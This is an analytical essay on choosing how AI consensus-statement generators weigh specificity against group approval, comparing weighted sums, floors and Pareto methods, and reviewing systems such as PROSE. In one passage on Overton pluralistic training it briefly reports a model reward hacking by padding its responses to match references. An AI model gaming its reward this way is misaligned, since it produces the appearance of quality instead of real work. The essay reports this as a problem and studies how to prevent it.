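The weighted sum is the objective J with fixed λ. B scores 0.30 higher than A in specificity and 0.10 lower in approval, so B beats A when 0.30λ > 0.10, or λ > 1/3. C scores 0.45 higher than B in specificity and 0.20 lower in approval, so C beats B when λ > 4/9. B therefore wins only for λ between 1/3 and 4/9. Because λ is fixed, a gain of 0.10 in specificity at λ = 0.4 offsets a loss of 0.04 in approval, whether nearly everybody supports the draft or hardly anybody does. A large enough gain in specificity can therefore make up for a large loss of support.

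The product gives A 0.18, B 0.40 and C 0.57. Doubling specificity exactly makes up for halving approval, and a draft that scores zero on either can't win. But these proportions only make sense if zero means "none". If we add 1 to every specificity score, the products become 1.08, 1.20 and 1.17, and B wins instead of C. Under a weighted sum, adding a constant never changes the winner. Many specificity measures, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5, have no natural zero, so the winner under the product may depend on where the scale happens to start.

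A floor on specificity treats any statement below it as useless, however popular, and gives no credit for extra detail above it. This suits a council officer who needs to know which rooms a rule covers and cares about little else. B wins with any floor above 0.20 and up to 0.50.

A floor on approval requires a draft to have a certain level of support before it can be issued in the group's name, much as some constitutions require a two-thirds majority. Support beyond the floor doesn't affect which draft is chosen. The rule therefore tends to choose a draft that barely meets the floor, which disadvantages people who would have supported a milder one. B wins with any floor above 0.60 and up to 0.80.

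*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) defends floors with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which is that people pursue their main goal and only require other things to be good enough. It also shows how to choose a floor from examples. The researchers generated 20 responses to each of a set of prompts, scored them for harmlessness with a reward model, and had GPT-4 judge whether each was harmless. The scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 was a reasonable floor. A designer could choose a floor for specificity in the same way, by asking people whether each of a few hundred old drafts would tell them what to do and setting the floor at the score above which most answers are yes.

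### A draft that no weight selects

Suppose the generator had written a slightly worse middle draft, B2, with approval of 0.75 and specificity of 0.45. Neither A nor C beats B2 on both measures, since A is vaguer and C is less popular. But B2 does not win at any λ, because it beats A only when λ is above 0.6 (0.25λ > 0.15) and beats C only when λ is below 0.3 (0.50λ < 0.15). By contrast, an approval floor of 0.70 excludes C and selects B2 over A.

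A graph of the drafts, with approval on one axis and specificity on the other, shows why. For a given λ, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the draft with the highest sum is the last one the line touches as it slides outwards. Changing λ only tilts the line. If a draft lies below the straight line joining two others, at least one of those two has a higher weighted sum whatever the value of λ. B2 lies below the line joining A and C, whose midpoint has approval of 0.75 and specificity of 0.575. The original B does not, because the point on that line with B's approval of 0.80 has specificity of only 0.45.

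A draft is on the frontier if no other draft is at least as good on both specificity and approval and better on at least one. B2 is on the frontier, in a part that curves inwards. *ParetoHqD* (2025) makes the same point about training data for language models, noting that only the endpoints can win under linear weights when the whole frontier curves inwards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses this by changing the weights during training, and reports better results on all objectives in fewer steps than with fixed weights.

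If random choice is acceptable, the dent matters less, because a system that tosses a coin between A and C gets the same approval as B2 on average, and more specificity. This is why *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that a designer needs the whole frontier only when the choice is deterministic and the rule is non-linear. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that random choice can do better than any fixed choice under welfare functions that favour equality. For example, if one draft suits only the first of two people and another suits only the second, tossing a coin gives each person an even chance of getting the draft that suits them.

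But these averages are taken over many coin tosses, while each group adopts only one statement. Under the coin toss, half of all groups would adopt a platitude and the other half would adopt a fine that many of their members oppose, so a citizens' assembly has good reason to prefer B2.

Floors can reach it, and so can Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proposes after showing that linear weights can miss undominated options. It takes the best score on each count, here 0.90 for approval and 0.95 for specificity, and measures how far each draft falls short. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps the larger result for each draft. The draft with the smallest result wins. With a weight of 1 on approval and 0.3 on specificity, A gets 0.225, B2 gets 0.15 and C gets 0.30, so B2 wins. Using this rule means treating a draft as only as good as its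 weaker side. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed version of the rule more robust to dents in the frontier than weighted sums when training a policy, though it still struggled where the frontier also had gaps.

Multiplying approval by specificity raised to a power can also select B2. Approval × specificity^0.25 is 0.60 for A, 0.61 for B2 and 0.59 for C, but these margins are so small that errors in the scores could easily change the ranking.

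### How the group score changes the trade

So far, approval has been a single number, but a more specific draft rarely lowers everyone's approval equally. Here are invented predictions for the four members that give the averages above.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Member 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Member 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Member 4 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
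| **Average** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Lowest** | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Moving from A to B barely lowers the first three members' approval but lowers the fourth's by 0.36. Average approval falls by 0.10, while minimum approval, which counts only the least satisfied member, falls by 0.36. If the welfare function uses the minimum instead of the average, A wins until λ reaches about 0.93, and then C wins. B never wins because it lies below the straight line between A and C on a graph of minimum approval against specificity. A designer who tuned λ to 0.4 using the average and then switched to the minimum for fairness would get the platitude back, even with λ unchanged.

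This is arguably right, since the fourth member may be the person who thinks the government has no business inside the home. But λ then has to be set for the minimum, and any value high enough to displace A selects the draft that this member rejects most. An approval floor gives more control. Requiring the lowest endorsement to be at least 0.40 would select B.

A ranked vote, such as the Habermas Machine's Schulze election, has no group score to add specificity to. A designer must therefore either include specificity in each person's predicted score or use it to filter the candidate statements.

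Without any adjustment for specificity, all four members rank A above B above C, and A wins unanimously. The election ignores how narrowly three of them prefer A to B. If the system adds λ times specificity to every predicted score, those three switch to B once λ passes about 0.07, and B beats A by three votes to one. If the system instead used a weighted sum of average approval and specificity, B would win only with λ above 1/3. The same value of λ can therefore be far too strong under one voting rule and too weak under another.

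The bonus is appealing because it changes the rankings of people who are nearly indifferent and leaves strong preferences alone. With the Habermas Machine's Bradley–Terry scores, a bonus that raises a more specific draft's score by 1.1 relative to another's triples the computed odds that a person prefers it. But the resulting ballots no longer predict how people would vote.

A filter doesn't change the ballots. If the system first removes drafts with specificity below 0.40, all four members rank B above C, and B wins. The filter also helps at the next stage, when the participants themselves rank a few winning drafts. Adding a specificity bonus to a real person's ranking would overrule that person. If A and B both reached this stage, the members would presumably choose A again, but the filter has already removed A.

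### Putting two scores on one scale

The effect of the weight λ depends on the units the designer chooses for approval and specificity. If approval runs from 1 to 7 and specificity is a log-probability difference that ranges over dozens of points, setting λ = 1 makes approval almost irrelevant.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, deal with this by giving every component a range from 0 to 1. Before the model being trained writes anything, other language models turn each prompt into a rubric of weighted criteria and, where possible, into small programs that check requirements such as length. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, which gives a rubric score s_r. The judge also gives the whole response a single overall score s_g, and the programs give a pass rate s_c. The reward is

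R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α),

or (s_r + α · s_g) / (1 + α) if the prompt has nothing for a program to check. (This α is a weight and has nothing to do with inequality.) With α = 1, the overall score has half the weight on some prompts and a third on others, depending on whether a program could check anything. A consensus system with an optional component would have the same problem, since its trade-off would shift from question to question.

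On RewardBench v2, a test of how well a scoring method ranks responses, the combined reward scored 85.1, against 77.0 for the rubric alone and 80.0 for the overall score alone. In a training experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over three benchmarks rose from 40.3 before training to 47.8 with the rubric and overall scores, and to 49.9 with the programs added. These results are decent evidence that each component can contribute, but they don't show that the weights were well chosen. Weng and colleagues reduced α steadily during training and didn't test other schedules. They also acknowledge that fixed averaging doesn't resolve severe disagreement between the components. That kind of disagreement occurs when a group likes a draft because it says little.

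None of this work concerned consensus statements, but the rubric would be easy to borrow. Before seeing any drafts, a model could list the points that a definite answer to the smoking question would have to settle, such as which rooms it covers, whether children must be present and who enforces it. A draft's specificity score would be the share of these points it settles, with the same list used for every draft.

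Another approach is to divide each score by its standard deviation among the competing drafts. For A, B and C, the standard deviation is about 0.125 for approval and 0.308 for specificity. B then wins for λ between 0.82 and 1.10, which includes equal weights. However, the winner now depends on which other drafts are in the set. If the generator also writes a vague draft that almost everybody dislikes, with approval of 0.10 and specificity of 0.20, the standard deviation of approval more than doubles, and the scaled approval differences among A, B and C shrink in proportion. Equal weights then select C. A designer can avoid this by calculating the standard deviations once, from a large set of old drafts.

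### Normalising during training

In reinforcement learning, the spread of the scores also determines what the generator learns. A common method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and adds up each response's rewards. It then subtracts the group's mean total from each response's total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training favours that response.

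*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalising the total reward loses information. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other earns both, the advantages are the same. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a related problem with normalising the total, in which correlated rewards with large scales can suppress the signal from smaller ones.

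Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by no more than 1.3 percentage points, because that reward was so much easier to earn that the model maximised it anyway. Of the reduced weights, only 0.25 made a clear difference.

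Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The weights also had more predictable effects after this change.

A generator can probably raise a specificity score more easily than it can win over a divided group, since adding a date or a sum of money takes only a few words. A designer who halves λ may therefore see little change. The designer could instead reward specificity only in drafts whose predicted approval passes a threshold, which would apply a version of the approval floor during training.

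The closest comparison that covers both specificity and approval comes from image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) observe that judging captions by preference can favour "fluent but generic descriptions", while rewarding usefulness alone can produce long, clumsy ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with equally weighted rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true of the picture and refer to something a person could point at. Coverage is the share of a reference caption's content that the caption includes, and language quality is a judge's rating. The table shows how well a model could answer questions about the picture from the caption alone (CaptionQA) and how the caption did in preference contests (CapArena).

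| Rewards | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All three | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without language quality | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without precision | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| All three, summed before normalising | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Removing the language reward raised the score on the questions by 1.3 points but lowered the score in the contests by 39. So a small gain in information can come with a large loss of approval when nothing in the objective prevents it. The last row suggests that how the rewards are combined can matter more than which rewards are included, since the same three rewards, combined differently, left the model worse than no training. However, a caption describes a picture and doesn't commit anyone to anything, so making it more informative doesn't lose readers for the same reason that adding a fine for smoking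 to a consensus statement does.

### Learning the weight from choices

A designer can infer λ from people's choices between drafts instead of picking it by hand. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Clicks to Preference* for a chatbot that suggests three follow-up questions. Their "reward fusion" had to combine many signals, including a model of which suggestions people click on, a score for variety and a penalty for text to which the original model assigns low probability.

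The method has two stages. It first takes pairs of suggestions, one better and one worse, and uses logistic regression to find weights w_j that make

Σⱼ wⱼ · (r_j(better) − r_j(worse)) > 0

for as many pairs as possible, with a penalty that keeps any single weight from growing too large. These weights fit the model that wrote the suggestions, but training changes the model. The researchers therefore watched each reward during training. They raised the weight of any reward that was falling, lowered the weight of any that dominated the total, and repeated this until every reward rose steadily.

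The final system scored 80 points higher than a prompted baseline in a count of useful suggestions across 100 conversations, and its click-through rate was 34.03 per cent higher in a week-long live test. Fine-tuning alone had raised the count by 39 points and the click-through rate by 24.73 per cent. Removing the variety reward reduced the 80-point gain to 62. The researchers also tested removing other rewards, but they never removed the fusion method, so the results don't show whether fitted weights are better than equal ones. This work didn't concern consensus statements either.

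For consensus statements, the second stage could continue indefinitely. A generator that is not yet on the frontier can improve approval and specificity together, but once it reaches the frontier, no choice of weights can raise one without lowering the other.

If people in the first stage choose the draft they agree with more, the fitted weight on specificity measures only how much specificity adds to agreement beyond what the approval model predicts, which might be zero or negative. The specificity term exists because agreement may understate the value of content, so a designer should ask a different question, such as which statement the group would be better off adopting, or which would be more useful to the council that has to act on it. The answers will depend on who is asked.

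The fit also needs many answers. Suppose people's choices follow a logistic formula in which the log-odds of choosing one draft over another are 10 times its advantage in approval plus 4 times its advantage in specificity. The implied λ is 4/10 = 0.4, in the middle of the range where B wins. Yet people would choose B over A, or B over C, only 55 per cent of the time. Telling 55 per cent from an even split would take roughly 400 comparisons of one pair. With fewer answers, a designer can try a few values of λ on old deliberations and keep the one whose selections most often match choices that were not used in any fitting.

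### Adjusting the weight to meet a target

A designer who finds λ hard to interpret can instead set a target for specificity and let an algorithm find λ. In training, the usual method starts with a low λ, raises it when the drafts' average specificity is below the target, and lowers it when the average is above.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, weigh helpfulness against harm without retraining the generator. They select responses by helpfulness minus λ times harm. Average harm never rises as λ rises, so they can find the smallest λ that meets a harm limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values on a small set of prompts. For one 3-billion-parameter model, that value was 0.6. A lower value exceeded the harm limit, and a value of 2 made responses less helpful but only slightly safer. In a consensus system,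 the score would be approval minus λ times vagueness.

The target holds only on average, so one group may get a platitude as long as another gets something very specific. Because the method still relies on a weighted sum, it also can't select drafts that lie in a dent in the trade-off curve between approval and specificity. If every group had drafts A, B2 and C, average specificity would jump from 0.20 to 0.95 as λ passed 0.4, and no weight would give anything in between. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the weight may not suit prompts unlike those used to find it.

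They also found a problem with using one model to judge both scores. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for two separately trained scoring models. Its ratings of the selected responses barely changed when λ did. A single judge of approval and specificity may likewise rate a well-written draft highly on both, hiding the trade-off that λ is meant to control.

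### A best-of-n procedure that shows the frontier

When every weight requires its own training run, the designer has to guess which weights to try, and evenly spaced weights may be a poor choice. Trying λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the first three drafts would find A and C but not B. *SURF* (2026) instead chooses weights that space the solutions evenly along the frontier. Best-of-n selection doesn't need weights, because a program can compare all the drafts directly. The following procedure combines these ideas, though nobody appears to have tested it on real groups.

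1. Choose the specificity measure, the welfare function and the selection rule before generating any drafts, and write down the reason for the rule. If the rule uses a floor, ask the group or the body that commissioned the statement to set it.
2. Generate n drafts, with n at least 16. Ask for a general statement in some prompts and for a definite rule in others, so that the pool contains both.
3. Predict each member's endorsement of each draft, and calculate the average and the lowest. Score specificity with a different model, and keep the original units.
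4. Remove every draft that another draft matches or beats on both approval and specificity, with at least one strict improvement. The remaining drafts are the frontier.
5. Score the frontier drafts again with fresh queries or another model. An approval floor tends to select drafts whose approval the first model overestimated, because those are the ones that just clear it.
6. Publish the full text of every frontier draft with its average approval, lowest endorsement, specificity and the range of λ that would select it. For B that range is 1/3 to 4/9, and for B2 it is "none".
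7. Apply the rule from step 1 and mark the draft it selects. Then show the group that draft with its nearest neighbours on the frontier, one more popular and one more specific, and let the members vote on which to adopt.

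## What have consensus systems tried, and what did they report?

At least one published system, the Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE), already deducts points from drafts for being general. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) tested it on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving a town. PROSE writes several statements, each for a different part of the group, while most other systems write one statement for everybody. Boehmer and colleagues count the two DeepMind systems among these single-statement systems, as well as Supernotes, De and colleagues' 2025 system for crowd-sourced fact-checking.

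When a statement is written for only part of a group, fewer people have to accept it, so there is less pressure to use general wording even without a specificity term. This makes it harder to tell how much the term itself contributes.

### A statement for each part of the group

PROSE builds on an earlier project with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2023). In it, Fish, Gölz and colleagues set out to summarise the opinions of a large group in a fixed number of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure looks for a statement that some 20 people would rate highly, assigns it to the 20 who rate it highest, and repeats the search among the remaining 80.

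Fish and colleagues use two kinds of query to a language model. One predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. The other asks for the statement that maximizes the r-th highest rating among a set of people. If r equals the size of the set, the query maximizes the lowest rating and returns what they call a lowest common denominator. If r is 1, it returns a statement that suits one person exactly and may repel the rest. So r controls how many people a statement must please, and a smaller r leaves more room for specific wording.

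If the model answers both queries perfectly, the procedure guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. This means that whenever a group is large enough to deserve its own statement, and every member would give some possible statement at least a certain rating, at least one member receives a statement they rate at least that highly.

The project has no separate specificity term, but its rating question has a similar effect. Participants rate how well a statement captures their viewpoint, and in the model, a rating is how accurately and completely the statement does so, so a weaker statement can lose support. Suppose the five wage-earners, who want minimums of £11 to £15, rate a wage floor 6 if it matches their own figure and one point lower for every pound of difference, and give "fair" a 2 because it is so uninformative.

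| Statement | Wants £11 | Wants £12 | Wants £13 | Wants £14 | Wants £15 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages should be fair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| At least £11 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| At least £13 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If people endorsed everything that followed from their own view, "at least £11" would have five supporters and "at least £13" only three. Here, though, "at least £13" has the highest minimum rating, so a system that considered only the lowest rating would choose it. A slate of two statements could do better still, because "at least £12" would get no rating below 5 from the three people who want the least, and "at least £14" would get a 6 and a 5 from the other two.

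Fish and colleagues considered representing each person with several statements, each covering one aspect of that person's view. They rejected this because it would produce slates of "vague, inoffensive statements" that reveal little about how opinions are distributed.

They also changed the rating scale for their later pilot, on abortion policy. The new scale runs from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", with "well" at the midpoint, so most of the upper half is for degrees of strong approval. They wanted people to be able to distinguish a statement they broadly agree with from one that matches their view in detail, since both would get the same rating on many agreement scales.

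### Why smaller groups got better drafts

When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opinions of a large set of people at once, its statements tended to be "milquetoast". They suspected that it was writing for everyone instead of for a subgroup with a common view. Changing r, the number of people the statement was meant to satisfy, also had little effect, even though a statement that a few people rate highly should look quite different from one that many people rate moderately.

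They responded by drafting statements from several subsets of participants and using predicted ratings to choose among them. In a test, they drew 40 of their 100 participants at random and looked for a statement whose 20th-highest rating was as high as possible, so that it would please half of the 40. They repeated this 50 times, each time prompting the model with all 40 people, with five random people, with one random person, and with six people of similar opinions.

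Drafts based on six similar people were the most reliable. Their 20th-best predicted rating was always above 2.7 on a five-level scale, but they were the best of the four drafts only about a third of the time. Drafts based on all 40 people were sometimes very good, but they scored a mediocre 2 to 2.8 more often than drafts based on five random people. Taking the best of all four drafts usually gave a rating above 3.2.

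A system that needs only one consensus statement could also draft candidates from small, like-minded subgroups, then choose among them by the whole group's predicted endorsement. This is one way to put more definite candidates in the pool for best-of-n selection. However, this test shows only that small groups gave drafts with better predicted support, because nobody scored the drafts for specificity.

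### What people thought of the slates

In the first pilot, in November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked how far chatbots should adapt their answers to individual users. They wanted guidelines that developers could act on, so they required each statement to give the most important rule for personalisation, a brief justification and an example. They surveyed 100 US residents, generated five statements, and asked 100 other residents to rate them. After the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, 75 of the 100 said that theirs captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

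The rules themselves were still general despite the format. One statement is that chatbots should avoid false or misleading information, which hardly anyone would oppose. The other four all concern privacy or users' control over their data. Their examples mention dietary preferences, past travels and health advice, but an example can add detail without narrowing the rule it illustrates. The repetition may simply reflect what participants thought, since 72 of the first 100 had raised privacy or user control in their own words, although the introductory material had mentioned neither.

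The ratings are also weaker evidence of content than they look. GPT-4 wrote six example statements for the first survey without seeing any participant's answers. One proposed a definite rule, that chatbots should always offer an opt-out from personalisation, and 49 of the 100 participants said it captured their opinion "perfectly". A text can therefore earn top ratings from nearly half a group without drawing on anything the group said.

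The people who rated the final slate had read only a short introduction to the topic, while the first group had worked through scenarios and written out their views. Someone who has barely thought about chatbot personalisation may find that a general principle captures their whole view. Ratings from people who have just deliberated would be a harder test.

This problem should affect the later pilot on abortion less, since most people already have a view on the topic. In that pilot, 84 of 100 new participants said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". GPT-4o also predicted participants' ratings reasonably well. For statements it had not seen a participant rate, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average on the seven-point scale, and it put pairs of unequal ratings in the right order 86.7 per cent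 of the time.

These figures are impressive, but they describe the whole system, so they don't show how much of the result came from asking about completeness, from the choice of scale or from splitting people into groups.

### The deduction in PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues wanted a version that would work from whatever text people had already written, such as a review or an online comment, without a survey. They found that language models tended to rate short, generic statements more favourably, and added a correction. For every person and statement, GPT-4o gives two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement is how far the person would agree with the statement. Specificity is how many of the details in that person's own text appear in it. PROSE then calculates

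utility = agreement − c · (6 − specificity) / 5.

The coefficient c sets the strength of the correction. Boehmer and colleagues used c = 1, so the deduction ranges from zero for a statement with all of a person's details to one point for a completely general one. One point of specificity is therefore worth 0.2 points of agreement.

Suppose a resident has written that Fairview Avenue needs a roundabout by the park. With invented scores, the correction works like this:

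| Statement | Agreement | Specificity | Utility, c = 0 | Utility, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic needs fixing | 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Fairview Avenue needs a roundabout | 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Fairview Avenue needs a roundabout, paid for by a parking charge | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The correction breaks the tie between the platitude and the roundabout in favor of the roundabout. The proposal with a parking charge still loses to the platitude unless c is above 2.5. At the strength Boehmer and colleagues chose, the correction mostly affects the choice between statements that a person likes about equally, so the system seldom gives up much agreement for content.

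A draft's specificity score also differs by member, depending on whose details it contains, so the term resembles an informativeness reward more than a count of what a statement rules out. A text that repeated a resident's reasons and proposed nothing could score well. The generator's instructions work against this by calling for "a single, clear stance" and prohibiting a list of several viewpoints. They also call for a "VERY HIGH" level of detail.

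### A price for every word

In PROSE, the designer sets a total number of words, B, rather than a number of statements, and the n people share those words equally. A statement of w words can enter the slate only if it has at least w · n / B supporters, rounded up. In the Bowling Green test, 41 people shared 164 words, or four words each, so an eight-word statement needed two supporters and a 20-word statement needed five.

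PROSE first counts people as supporters of a statement only if their predicted utility for it is at least 5.5. It drafts statements at various word limits, starting with the longest, and checks whether any candidate has as many supporters as its length requires. If one does, PROSE adds it and removes only that required number of supporters, starting with those who like it most. When no more statements qualify, it lowers the threshold to 5, then 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

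The deduction has its clearest effect when the bar is highest. A completely general statement can't score above 5, so it can't enter while the bar is at 5.5, however much people agree with it. The available words therefore go first to statements containing people's own details. Once the bar drops to 5, a completely general statement with perfect agreement can enter.

The budget rule limits platitudes in another way. If 30 of the 41 residents like an eight-word platitude, it uses up only two residents' shares of the words, and the other 28 keep theirs. A popular general statement therefore can't stand for most of the group, as it could in a system that issues a single text. But the same rule makes detail harder to include. Adding four words to a statement in Bowling Green requires another supporter, so a qualification that matters to one person has to be worth including to someone else too.

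To keep the statements meaningful, Boehmer and colleagues also required at least ten words for the drug reviews and eight for Bowling Green, and waived this minimum once the bar reached 0. Many statements in the published slates are shorter, including 11 of the 19 for Bowling Green, such as "Refugees enrich communities and deserve warm welcomes". The minimum may have applied to the word limit given to the generator rather than to the text it returned, since GPT-4o often writes less than its limit allows. A system that relies on a minimum length would need to check it against the finished text.

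The Bowling Green slate also shows that these measures still leave generic text. The slate makes specific proposals, such as traffic cameras and countywide high-speed internet as a public utility. But it also makes generic claims, such as that Bowling Green "desperately needs better traffic solutions" and that schools must address bullying immediately and effectively. Each of the 19 statements represents about two people on average, so a statement can be generic even when it represents very few people.

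Boehmer and colleagues explain part of this pattern. When the bar is high, the system often drafts a longer statement that falls just short of the support it needs, then finds and adds a shorter one that a few of the same people rate very highly. By the time the bar has dropped far enough for the longer statement, some of its supporters have gone, so it no longer qualifies. The short statements score well partly because many people had written only a comment or two. If someone wrote only that traffic is bad, a short complaint about traffic contains all of their details and loses nothing under the specificity term.

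### What the PROSE tests measured

The people who wrote the reviews and comments were not available to rate the slates, so Boehmer and colleagues also used GPT-4o for this, with a different prompt. The model reasoned step by step about what a statement left out or contradicted, then scored from 1 to 6 how much of the person's opinion the statement captured. The table compares PROSE with two of the four other methods tested. One was a clustering method that grouped people by the similarity of their texts and wrote one statement per group. The other was PROSE itself, limited to five statements of any length.

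| Source of opinions | PROSE | Clustering | Five statements of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Birth control reviews, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| Reviews of a weight-loss drug | 3.39 | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| Bowling Green suggestions | 3.54 | 2.79 | 2.76 |

PROSE had the highest average in all four cases. Its lead over these two alternatives was statistically significant except where the averages were 3.39 and 3.20 (p = 0.224).

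The comparison with clustering is the closest thing to a test of the specificity term, because both methods gave the generator the same instructions, including to write in very high detail. But the clustering method also lacked the descending threshold, the choice among many candidates and the rule for allocating words. Any of these could account for the gap. Boehmer and colleagues don't report a run with c set to 0.

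The slates in the last column were two to three times as long as the others and full of detail. One Bowling Green statement includes demands for turn lanes, traffic cameras, better internet, an ice rink and a bypass. It still scored worse, presumably because it had to represent about eight people, most of whom had asked for one or two of these things. Details that other people asked for do little for the person being represented, and a judge that sees only the statement would miss this.

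In one check, Boehmer and colleagues compared PROSE's predicted utilities with real votes from 51 participants in the original Bowling Green discussion who had voted both for and against other people's comments. For 84 per cent of them, the predicted utility was higher on average for the comments they had supported than for those they had opposed (interval 72.5 to 92.1 per cent). The step-by-step judge reached the same figure. Boehmer and colleagues don't report the same check with agreement alone, which would need no new participants and would show whether the specificity term makes the prediction of votes better or worse.

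### Comparing a draft with the average statement

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, uses reinforcement learning to make AI-written group statements harder to manipulate, with data from a 2023 deliberative experiment in the UK. The training reward compares a statement's similarity to a reference statement with its similarity to a generic baseline, which is the average of many other consensus statements.

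The average embedding of many statements on different subjects retains mostly what they have in common, such as talk of balance and fairness, so a draft close to it could have come from almost any group. The simplest score is the draft's similarity to the reference minus its similarity to this average. In an invented example, a platitude with similarities of 0.70 to the reference and 0.75 to the average scores −0.05, while a definite statement with similarities of 0.80 and 0.50 scores 0.30. Such a reward could therefore penalize generic wording, using embeddings roughly as the likelihood-ratio score uses probabilities.

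It would need some changes to serve that purpose in a live deliberation. The system needs a reference, which a group that has not yet agreed on anything doesn't have, but the members' own opinions could be used instead. The average should also come from statements on the same question, for the same reason that the likelihood-ratio score includes the question in both prompts.

Gudiño-Rosero built the system to make statements robust to manipulation. A robust statement can still contain very little information, so success at this goal wouldn't show that the statements had become more specific.

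### Rewarding distinct perspectives

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) provides the clearest test of a second term. It trains a model to answer a question with several defensible viewpoints rather than seek consensus. "Overton" refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time.

Their reward for a response is

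R = 1.5 · coverage + 0.3 · uniqueness + format.

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches. Uniqueness is the share of the response's perspectives that remain after a program merges near-duplicates. The format part adds at most 0.2 for following a template. The weights 1.5 and 0.3 are maximums, and the rewards rise towards them in steps.

Ignoring the steps, suppose there are five reference perspectives and a response lists six, of which three match a reference and two are near-duplicates of each other. Coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 5/6, so they contribute 0.90 and 0.25. Deleting one of the near-duplicates would add 0.05, while matching one more reference would add 0.30. The incentive to find missing views is therefore much stronger than the incentive to remove repeated ones.

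Pairing each perspective in the response with the most similar reference often matched several perspectives to the same reference, because the perspectives and references shared words with the question that made them look alike. Fu and colleagues replaced frequent words from the question with placeholders and accepted a pair only if each was the other's best match. Without this matching rule, the trained model's average score on questions with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

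The training data came from social situations paired with machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. A separate model scored the trained models by estimating how far each response supported each reference perspective. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.2 when the prompt asked for several viewpoints and 46.7 after training, compared with 39.2 for a prompted GPT-5.4. On a different benchmark of social and political questions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.326 to 0.359, and GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 0.441. Training and testing on the same kind of reference list probably explains some of the larger gain.

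Fu and colleagues then retrained the 3-billion-parameter model with different weights. The table gives results for questions with five and with ten reference perspectives.

| Coverage weight : uniqueness weight | Coverage score, 5 | Coverage score, 10 | Uniqueness, 5 | Uniqueness, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5 : 1 | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
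| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Giving uniqueness a small weight raised it by six to eight points without reducing coverage. Changing the ratio of coverage to uniqueness from 5:1 to 3:1 added less than one further point of uniqueness and lowered coverage by more than five points. This is what one would expect if the model began with some redundant text that it could drop without omitting any views.

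Without the uniqueness term, responses also kept growing after about 20 training steps, while those from the model trained with it settled into a stable length range. Fu and colleagues interpret the growth as reward hacking, in which the model adds text to raise its chance of matching a reference.

Applying the 5 : 1 ratio to consensus statements would be risky. Uniqueness compares the perspectives in one response with each other, not with what other groups would say, so five distinct platitudes could get full marks. The reward also does not depend on whether any particular group would endorse the result. The test design still applies, with one weight changed, the model retrained and both scores reported for each setting.

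### Comparisons with and without the term

| System | What favours specific text | Where it enters | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Ratings of how completely a statement captures a view; a prescribed format in one pilot | Predicted ratings and format | People's ratings of the finished slates |
| Boehmer and colleagues | A deduction of up to one point for missing details; a demand for very high detail; a minimum length | Selection and prompt | GPT-4o's estimates of how well people are represented |
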